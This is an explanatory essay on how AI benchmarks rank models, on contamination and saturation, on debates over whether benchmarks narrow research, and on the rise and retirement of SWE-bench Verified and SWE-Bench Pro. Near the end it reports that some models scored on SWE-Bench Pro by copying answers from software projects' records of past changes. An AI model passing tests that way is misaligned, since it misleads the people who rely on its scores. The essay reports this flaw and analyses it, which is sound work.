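When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding other models can change which model leads, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5. Then two weaker models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth there and its total rises to 6, so B wins with 5, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular language benchmarks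 can reorder the leaders in this way.

### Test questions on the web

ImageNet contestants in the same category had the same training images. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and may not know whether these include a benchmark's questions and answers. Such overlap is called contamination, and none of the protections above applies to it, because it happens during training, before anyone releases a score.

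Reusing a test set mostly left the ranking of models intact, but contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, can change it. Suppose Model A can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, and Model B can answer 65%. If A memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions during training and B saw none of them, A will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68% and rank above B.

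Hardt compares A to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam. He proposes training every model a little further on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all have had similar practice. This makes comparisons fairer when models differ in how familiar they are with a type of question. But the extra training doesn't erase answers a model has already memorised, and outsiders can't do it with a model whose owner doesn't let them train it.

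### How quickly tests saturate

Benchmarks can also saturate, so that they no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and classed 29 as highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected error of the difference

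index = e^(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best model gets 92% and the fifth 90%. The usual formula gives an expected error of 0.4 points, so R is about 5 and the index is nearly zero, which means the test separates the models well. But Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, here 100, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The expected error is then 4 points, R is 0.5, and the index is 0.78, so the same test counts as highly saturated.

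The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. With the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, but their order changed little, so the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the count. About 43% of the benchmarks from the last two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller expected error.

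Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks in the study were private, so this is weak evidence. Secrecy also wouldn't prevent saturation if models had really mastered a task, because they would all score highly on a hidden test too.

The study can't separate mastery from other causes, such as contamination. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, increasingly reflected exposure to the software projects it draws on.

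### Tests that keep changing

One answer is to keep updating the test. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for examples that the current best model gets wrong and add them to the data. Developers then build a better model on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress on dynamic benchmarks can stall after three rounds. They assumed that developers can always reduce a model's error on the current data to some level ε, such as 10%, but not to zero. If three successive models vote on each answer, their combined error falls to around ε², or roughly 1%, as long as the starting data resemble the real task. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error more.

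Later models can forget what earlier ones learned. After ten rounds, the data consist of the original examples and ten added sets. If these eleven parts have equal weight, each makes up about 9% of the data. A model allowed a 10% error rate can therefore get one whole part wrong, repeating mistakes that an earlier round had fixed.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the model makes real mistakes on another 5% of examples. About half of the model's apparent errors then come from bad labels, and these examples go into the next round. As the model improves, bad labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors, so the benchmark drifts away from the task it is meant to measure.

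A more complex design, which runs several dynamic benchmarks and combines their models, can reach an error of around ε³, but it takes much more work to organise. The proof concerns the worst case, so some dynamic benchmarks may keep improving for longer. However, the researchers found similar stalls when they simulated the process on two popular datasets.

The result doesn't apply to drawing a fresh sample of questions, as CASP does with new proteins. Fresh questions avoid reuse, and those written after a model's training has ended also reduce contamination. But the ImageNet retest showed that small differences in how people choose examples can move scores by 14 points. A higher score on this year's questions could mean better models or easier questions, and organisers can tell which only by running the old models on the new test.

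### What a better score promises

For image classification, the evidence supports trusting the ranking of models much more than their scores. ResNet-152 beat AlexNet on both the original ImageNet test and the new one, but its error rate was 22% on the original and 33% on the new test. The claim that programs had overtaken people on ImageNet is weak for the same reason, because it relies on the original scores. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people had no significant extra trouble with the new images that were hardest for the models.

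The ranking also carries over to some other uses. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets and found that the models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on those too. But conditions in a hospital or on a road can differ from those in all of these datasets. The program that recognised chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would have done just as well on new images with the same flaw.

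Public benchmarks are a weaker guide for buyers of language models, because contamination and the mixing of many tasks can change how models rank as well as their scores. A company choosing between two models can learn more by trying both on a few hundred of its own recent, unpublished tasks than from a gap of a point or two on a public leaderboard. But even with 400 tasks, two models that each get about 80% right on average can differ by five points through chance alone.

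## Do benchmarks narrow a field?

Even an accurate ranking can narrow a field. If a leaderboard correctly shows that one kind of method is ahead, researchers have good reason to drop other kinds, including some that might overtake it later and some that are better in ways the score ignores. Counts of dataset use and the study of disease genes are mostly evidence about which problems researchers choose, but critics of benchmarks also worry about which methods researchers keep working on and what they accept as progress.

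### A finite test for a general ability

Raji and colleagues take their title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its last door, labeled "Everything Else," leads outdoors. They think researchers overclaim in the same way when they treat ImageNet as a test of vision in general, or GLUE as a test of understanding language, because every dataset is a limited set of examples that particular people gathered for particular reasons.

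The makers of ImageNet and GLUE encouraged the mistake of treating a high score as evidence of a general ability. Fei-Fei Li described ImageNet as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and GLUE's creators presented it as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding. If GLUE's creators had started from a theory of what understanding a language involves and chosen tasks to match, a high score would be better evidence of that understanding. Raji and colleagues find that the tasks in such benchmarks are mostly whatever was easy to get. They also cite the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that large numbers of people had looked for the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on the study of plants or fungi.

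DARPA's first speech tests had a narrower aim, close to the job the agency wanted done. Raji and colleagues argue that vague tests of general ability bring back the exaggerated claims DARPA designed its scheme to prevent. Such tests can also narrow a field, because people who think a test covers an ability have little reason to study the parts it leaves out.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the best reply. For them, validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so a limited test can support a broad conclusion if certain extra assumptions hold:

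M(F) ∧ A → I

When researchers draw a conclusion from models' benchmark scores, they should state it, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, the claim that progress on ImageNet was progress in image classification assumes that model rankings carry over to other images, which the ImageNot experiment supports. It also assumes that naming one object per photograph is most of what people mean by classifying images, which is doubtful. The claim should then be narrowed to something like "programs got better at naming the main object in web photographs", which is still worth knowing.

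The same procedure helps keep researchers from abandoning a question too early because of a low score. In 2017 sociologists ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly, and researchers asked whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that concluding this requires ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as too few people in the data or missing information about them.

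Their reply works better for vision than for language. Nobody has a list of everything people do with language, so researchers can't draw a fair sample of tasks the way a pollster draws names at random from a list of voters. For general abilities, it is very hard to check the assumption that the tasks are representative, and Raji's criticism on that point still holds.

### The choice of tasks

The choice of tasks in a benchmark may determine which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues collected the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and ranked the models again using only four tasks at a time. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different lists of the top three.

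They found the same thing in other benchmarks that combine many tasks. The Long Range Arena compares eleven models that handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they list separately, and leaving out a single task changed the overall winner in two of the four cases they show. In a benchmark of 19 vision tasks, the rankings on individual tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking. On the scale they used, that means about 80% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

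The tasks may also favour a whole family of methods. In seven of GLUE's tasks, a program compares two pieces of text, for instance to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. That suits the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that relates every word in its input to every other. Dehghani and colleagues argue that equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on other designs, such as convolutional networks for text. Nearly everyone proposing a language model reported a GLUE score, so designs that suited it got more attention and tuning, which raised their scores further.

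The re-ranking results are weaker evidence of narrowing than they look. A count of different rankings counts a swap between two models a tenth of a point apart the same as a swap between the best and the worst. Many of the 55 models were variations on the Transformer, and close relatives are likely to have similar scores. The ImageNet designs, which differed more, kept their order on ImageNot. So the choice of tasks clearly determines the order of models with similar scores. The claim that it also determines which family of methods a field adopts rests mainly on the argument about GLUE, which is plausible but isn't an experiment. Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with "incredible progress" and want better ones rather than fewer.

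### Winning without knowing why

A leaderboard shows which method won, but someone who wants to build a better method also needs to know why it won. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, made this complaint about research on programs that search for solutions to hard mathematical problems. He thought most experiments were more like track meets than science, because entrants packed in every clever device they could think of and nobody could tell which one made the difference. He compared this to structural engineers learning only from contests between whole bridges.

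Hooker described how a set of test problems can narrow a field without anyone intending it, as "problems begin to design algorithms." A problem usually enters the literature in a paper whose new method solves it well. Once a set of such problems becomes standard, a method with different strengths scores badly on it, and its inventor gives up or can't publish.

His best example comes from linear programming, which companies use to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of limits. For decades they relied on the simplex method. Rival interior-point methods appeared just before simplex programs improved sharply. Three researchers who worked on both suggested that if interior-point methods had arrived a couple of years later, people might have judged them too unpromising to pursue.

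Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead, and he illustrated them with the satisfiability problem. Given statements such as "x or y" and "x or not y", a program has to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every statement is true. A common method guesses a value for one variable, simplifies the statements and continues, going back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. Its speed depends heavily on the rule for choosing the next variable. One explanation for why some rules work well was that they leave a problem that is likely to have a solution, and another was that they simplify the statements as much as possible. In the study he describes, researchers built mathematical models of both explanations and tested the predictions with plain programs. Only the second explanation's predictions held up. The plain programs were slower than others in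 the literature, so the study had no value by the field's usual standard.

Shared tests can help explain a method's success if researchers change one thing at a time, as BBN did with its pronunciations. Many machine learning papers now include ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time and report how far the score falls. An ablation shows which part matters on that test, but not why it matters or whether it will matter elsewhere. Hooker thought that the DIMACS challenges, a series of shared tests for algorithms, had made experiments in his field more responsible, but that competition suited development and not research.

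### From many values to one

Koch and Peterson make the broadest case that benchmarks narrow a field. They distinguish two ways in which scientists decide what counts as progress.

| | Organic evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The whole field, as people use a result or ignore it | A central body that sets the task and the measure |
| What counts | Many values, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanation | One value or a few |
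| How long it takes | Often years | Almost no time |
| Examples | Peer review and citation | Clinical trials and benchmarks |

Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for practical applications. AI is unusual because benchmarks became the main way of judging all its research. Koch and Peterson argue that this happened in two stages.

From 1987 to about 2012, test-set accuracy mattered most, but researchers valued other things too. Theorists asked how much data and computing a method needed, and how simple it was. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, invited papers that judged methods by theory or by comparison with human psychology. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose method A gets 80% right after 100 examples and 88% after a million, while method B gets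 60% and then 95%. A learning curve shows that A is better for anyone with little data, which readers can't see in the tables of final scores that later replaced these curves.

The second stage began when neural networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They could exploit graphics processors and very large datasets in ways other methods couldn't, so their scores kept rising as people made them bigger. The safest way for a researcher to set a record was to make a small change to the current best model. Companies had the data and the computers, and reason to prefer a predictable gain to a risky idea. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from adding data and computing might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed".

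Large neural networks also weakened the alternatives to benchmarks. They have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can easily tell why they give a particular answer. Theorists couldn't prove much about them, and reviewers had little besides scores to judge them by. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy of large networks, and the networks' opacity made the field more dependent on benchmarks. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can produce very large harvests but reduces variety.

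### The evidence for a monoculture

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials from DARPA and NIST, inventors of early statistical methods at Bell Labs and BBN, researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple, and well-known critics of deep learning. Many leading figures of the first decades had died, so for that period they relied on archives and on people who had trained in the same departments. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming tool for neural networks, told them, "We're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." Melanie Mitchell, a prominent critic, said deep learning seemed to her like trial and error without a theory.

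Researchers had argued about this publicly in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in their speech accepting a NeurIPS award for a ten-year-old paper. Yann LeCun replied angrily that ignoring methods that work better because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them elsewhere. In his comparison, the street light stands for theory rather than data.

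These interviews are good evidence of how some influential people understand their field, but not of how common their views are. Koch and Peterson therefore also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast new papers on each were appearing. Before 2013, different approaches were popular at different times. Decision trees, which sort examples through a chain of simple questions, were popular early on. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, took over in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models, which reason with probabilities, gained ground in the 2000s. In 2013 the rate of new papers on neural networks shot up, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

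A method's share of a growing field falls if the number of papers using it stays the same. If 100 of a field's 1,000 papers a year use decision trees, and the field grows to 5,000 papers while the number using decision trees stays at 100, their share falls from 10% to 2%. Koch and Peterson reasonably treat this as a loss of relevance. But the change is milder than "monoculture" suggests, since about as many people were publishing on the older methods as before. The field narrowed mostly because nearly all the growth went to neural networks.

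The count also can't show that benchmarks caused the change. Neural networks translated text and recognised speech and pictures better than their rivals, and people would probably have moved to them under any system that rewarded results. The strongest evidence against blaming benchmarks is that AI researchers had competed on them for 25 years before 2012, and several families of methods did well during that time. On this evidence, benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture, but they seem to do so when one method's score keeps rising with more spending and the others' scores don't.

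Koch and Peterson concede that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it accepted tasks and measures from outside, and that large neural networks brought it closer to its original goal of general AI. They write that passing the Turing test took "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind". They call the question of whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge "unanswerable". They object to consequences such as models that nobody can explain, heavy use of electricity and training data gathered without consent. Chollet expected the approach to run into diminishing returns, guessing that a $10 billion training run might give a model perhaps 20% better, but models have improved by far more than that since.

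### The speed of fields that keep score

The statistician David Donoho sees the same history as a success that other sciences should copy. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that some fields have reached "frictionless reproducibility", a state in which anyone can rerun and improve on published work with almost no effort. He identifies three ingredients of this state and explains what each contributes by describing what happens without it.

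| Ingredient left out | What remains | What researchers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scored challenges | Shared data and code | A common target and a way to tell whether a change is an improvement |
| Shared code | A contest on common data | The chance to inspect and build on the winner's program |
| Shared data | A contest on private data | The means to repeat the result |

With all three in place, researchers download the best existing program, change it, score it and publish the new version for the next group to change. Donoho says such fields progress dramatically faster than before. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) calls frictionless reproducibility a superpower and proposes ways for cognitive science to adopt it. It cites a check of published work in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be repeated.

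It is harder to say how much of the speed comes from the scoring. Fields that reached this state also had cheap digital data and ever faster computers, and nobody has compared them with similar fields that shared data and code but held no scored contests. This matters for the argument about narrowing because, of the three practices, only scored contests push researchers towards a particular method.

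Recht, who called deep learning alchemy and later led the ImageNet retest, also wrote one of the 16 discussions that the journal printed with the article, according to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes him likening machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, a program that makes many variations on a solution and breeds from the best. He writes that it "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". Both sides can cite that sentence, because thousands of people making small improvements towards the same goal progress quickly but neglect goals where they can't see how to improve step by step.

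Mark Liberman defends shared benchmarks more for keeping research honest than for speeding it up. Church's *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Charles Wayne, reproduces Liberman's summary of what the common task method achieved, in which he judges that "glamour and deceit have been mostly avoided". In *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the speech researcher, Liberman rated Jelinek's part in spreading competitive evaluation above his technical work. If Liberman is right, a field without scores would have a wider range of approaches, but also more that don't work and no quick way to identify them. His defence is strong for speech recognition and translation, where the task is clear, but weaker for the vague general tests that Raji and colleagues criticise.

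Benchmarks can also protect outsiders. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes machine learning as a field where anything goes and the benchmark is the only check. A newcomer doesn't need a respected theory or a famous supervisor to post a good score. The Toronto team, for example, won over most of its rivals within a year of the 2012 contest. Hardt still accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks, especially the argument that they favour large companies. He writes that the case against benchmarks is clear, while the scientific case for them is much less clear.

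### Room for work that has no score

Two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) argue that the field should keep its benchmarks but rely on them less.

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait evolves for one purpose and later serves another, as when bones from the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. They argue that a research idea can also find a second use, but only if people keep it alive in the meantime. Language researchers working on translation developed attention, a technique that lets a network look back at the relevant words. The Transformer grew out of it, and DeepMind adapted that design for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The translation researchers hadn't planned for this use. If benchmarks had pushed a community like theirs out of AI, nobody would have seen the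 loss, which Lotfi and colleagues call the exaptation tax.

One proposal is for conferences to score papers in several ways and accept the best from each list, instead of combining everything into one judgement.

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

The average selects papers A and B, while separate lists select C, the most novel, and D, the best performer. The separate lists include C, which the average would never have selected, but exclude A, the most rounded paper. A conference with more places could accept A, C and D, so the proposal is partly a request for more places.

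Lotfi and colleagues also propose choosing at random among papers that pass a basic standard and are nearly equal. Hurried reviewers tend to rely on things that are easy to check, such as benchmark results, so they all make the same mistake, which a lottery would avoid. Some research funders already use lotteries this way. Other proposals include longer funding periods, venues that accept work that can't be compared on a leaderboard, and treating disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a paper may be promising. Lotfi and colleagues cite the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as a partial model, since it doesn't require novelty or a benchmark gain.

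In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that a paper should state an idea about how learning systems work, say what pattern the idea predicts in a real model, and run an experiment to look for that pattern. For example, the technique mixup trains an image classifier on blends of two pictures, and the idea is that this makes the network behave smoothly between examples. If so, its scores for "cat" and "dog" should change along roughly a straight line as a picture of a cat gradually turns into a picture of a dog, which an experimenter can measure. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers shouldn't reject such a paper mainly because it sets no benchmark record. Hooker made a similar proposal in 1995, and Diaz-Rodriguez adds that small experiments let poorer laboratories take part.

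*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats benchmarking as an avoidable injustice that shapes who gets recognition and who does the work. It recommends research that serves the collective good and more collective forms of testing, such as red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system fail. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) instead calls for one unified, constantly updated and quality-controlled framework. That would make scores more trustworthy, but it would probably also increase the pressure on everyone to pursue the same ones.

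Under the plans for plural evaluation, scoring novelty and conceptual ambition gives power back to reviewers and their tastes, because both are matters of judgement. Goodhart's law applies to novelty scores too, since people will learn to make ordinary work look original once a high score can get a paper into a conference.

### Would the neglected methods have paid off?

Both sides agree that benchmarks sped up AI research and that much of it now follows one approach, but they disagree about what the field gave up.

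The critics' best examples are methods that lost out for years before they succeeded. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but older statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until about 2014. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design for processing sequences such as speech, also dates from 1997. It attracted little attention while support vector machines were in fashion, but later ran in voice assistants used by millions of people. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks delayed such methods, because a new approach has to compete with rivals that have had years of tuning.

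Both delays have another explanation. Neural translation also needed more data and faster processors, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. If those were the bottleneck, a hundred more researchers working on it in 2003 might have achieved little, and the benchmarks of the time correctly ranked it below its rivals. The examples are also all methods that eventually succeeded. For every LSTM there may be dozens of methods that were rightly abandoned, and nobody writes their history. Church's complaint that his field no longer had room for anything else is open to the same doubt.

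One of their examples suggests that reviewers already make some room for papers that don't claim to beat existing methods. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, made no such claim, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

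Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe innovations that never happened. They draw a comparison with conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they accept that computing costs, the role of industry and agreement on methods that work all contributed. The conservation argument is a reasonable case for spending something on neglected work, but it doesn't help decide how much, because that depends on how often abandoned ideas turn out to be good.

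### Did AI explore more before it kept score?

The other disagreement is about what a field without benchmarks would look like. AI was such a field until the 1980s. Koch and Peterson describe a period with many theories. Some researchers modelled human problem-solving, others worked in formal logic, and others built networks inspired by the brain. But they couldn't agree on what would count as evidence, and they mostly talked to others in their own school.

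The field was not open to everyone, either. From the 1960s DARPA gave large grants with few conditions to a handful of universities. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from the system, recalled that there was an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of the leading figures were in. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" to tell good projects from bad.

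A field without scores could also shut down a promising line of research. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved a simple kind of neural network couldn't solve certain easy problems and dismissed most writing on the subject. Work on neural networks all but stopped until the 1980s, when researchers showed that the proof didn't apply to networks with extra layers. Argument and reputation caused the kind of narrowing that critics now blame on benchmarks, and in 2012 a benchmark helped to reverse it. In the late 1980s the field as a whole also lost its funding, after companies had promised more than their systems could deliver, which left fewer people to explore any approach.

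This history weakens the idea that removing benchmarks would bring variety back. It is weaker evidence about a field that combines benchmarks with other standards, as AI did between 1987 and 2012, when reviewers looked beyond accuracy and no single method dominated. But computers at the time were too slow for any one family of methods to far outperform the others, so the variety may have come more from slow hardware than from the reviewers' standards.

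## Who sets the benchmarks that AI companies compete on?

When conferences published most AI results, reviewers decided which scores a paper needed. Companies now build the leading models and announce them in blog posts, and each company chooses which benchmarks to report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that these announcements largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public.

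People outside the AI companies can still write the benchmarks these companies compete on. A university team built SWE-bench, a programming benchmark that became a standard feature of model launches. The companies that competed on it later rewrote it, and one of them told the others to stop using it.

### Real bugs as test questions

Open-source software projects keep public lists of issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for new features. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests that check the change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark:

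1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python.
2. They kept the ones that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only cases where at least one test failed before it and passed after it.

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. In each one, a model receives a GitHub issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It solves the task only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed about 33 of them.

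The models of 2023 couldn't read that much code, so a search program picked out files for them. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. It still solved only 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files the human programmer had edited, so finding the right place was only part of the difficulty.

Jimenez and colleagues worried that low scores on SWE-bench would intimidate newcomers, so they released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, along with about 19,000 practice tasks from 37 other projects. They also kept public leaderboards that anyone could submit to.

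### The rush to build coding agents

Much of the early progress on SWE-bench came from scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it search files, run code and see the results. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Researchers call a model with its scaffold an agent if the model chooses each step based on the results so far.

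In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced who submitted the 212 entries that two of the leaderboards had received by September 2025. The first entries came from university teams, and none solved more than about 20% of the tasks. Other organisations joined in May and June 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version discussed below, companies made up 64% of the submitters, and the best entry solved 76.8% of the tasks.

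 Over a third of all entries (76) belonged to products that the public could already use, so a good score was also an advertisement.

The number of research papers grew similarly. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, count 35 papers on agents for this task in 2024 and 122 in 2025. Researchers also moved from designing scaffolds to training models specifically for the task. Of 39 notable models released between February 2025 and May 2026, 24 were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success. SWE-bench's format suits this method because the tests that score a solution can also supply the reward.

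*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) credits SWE-bench with significantly accelerating work on coding agents. The timing fits, but programming was one of the most obvious ways to make money from language models, and companies would have worked on it without the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues find that the early successors to SWE-bench concentrated, as it did, on fixing bugs in Python libraries and developer tools. Other languages and other kinds of maintenance came later. So the benchmark probably influenced which programming tasks people studied first more than whether they studied programming.

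### A company edits the test

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge whether its models could work without supervision, one of the risks it tracks before a release. It found that some tasks were unfair. In one, a user had reported that a function in a machine learning library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

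OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each. It removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set.

The new set was easier on average, which explains part of the jump. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score on Verified was therefore mostly evidence that a model could make short fixes.

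### Why OpenAI abandoned it

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked features the issue didn't ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the task described only one.

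Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair task and no others would score at most 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had audited only tasks that were difficult for its own model.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that wasn't in the issue but appeared in the project's later release notes. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in six months. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the issue for at least some of them, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number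 to do so.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It was hardly neutral, since Martinez and Franch had found that most of the top entries ran on Claude models from Anthropic, a competitor. But others could check OpenAI's examples, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The replacement that OpenAI recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, had longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Within the year, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. A software review flagged 27.4% of them. In about 4% the tests were too lenient, which helps a model, so at least 23% had a different flaw, usually one that rejects correct work. A model that solved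 only fair tasks would therefore have scored at most about 77%, below the 80.3% record.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied the answers from the software projects' own records of past changes.

### Coding tests in late 2026

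No single test has replaced SWE-bench. When the software company Cognition released a coding model on 24 November 2026, its main comparison table listed five coding benchmarks, but not SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro. The scores below come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

| Benchmark | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
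| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 31.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

Cognition's model, SWE-2.1, scores twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode but ten points lower on Terminal-Bench. GPT-6.2 Sol ranks first of the table's eight models on ProgramBench and last on SWE-Atlas QA. A company choosing among five such tests can often find one that makes its product look good, but Cognition published results for all five, and SWE-2.1 came first on none of them.

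Newer benchmarks try to avoid SWE-bench's faults. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks instead of taking them from old pull requests, and keeps 76 secret. For nearly half of the tasks, the scoring program must also correctly classify trial answers, including valid alternative solutions and lazy ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of such work.

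### A test meant to change the subject

SWE-bench's creators measured something companies already wanted. François Chollet, who told Koch and Peterson that AI researchers were doing engineering, not science, wanted to redirect research. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. It proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

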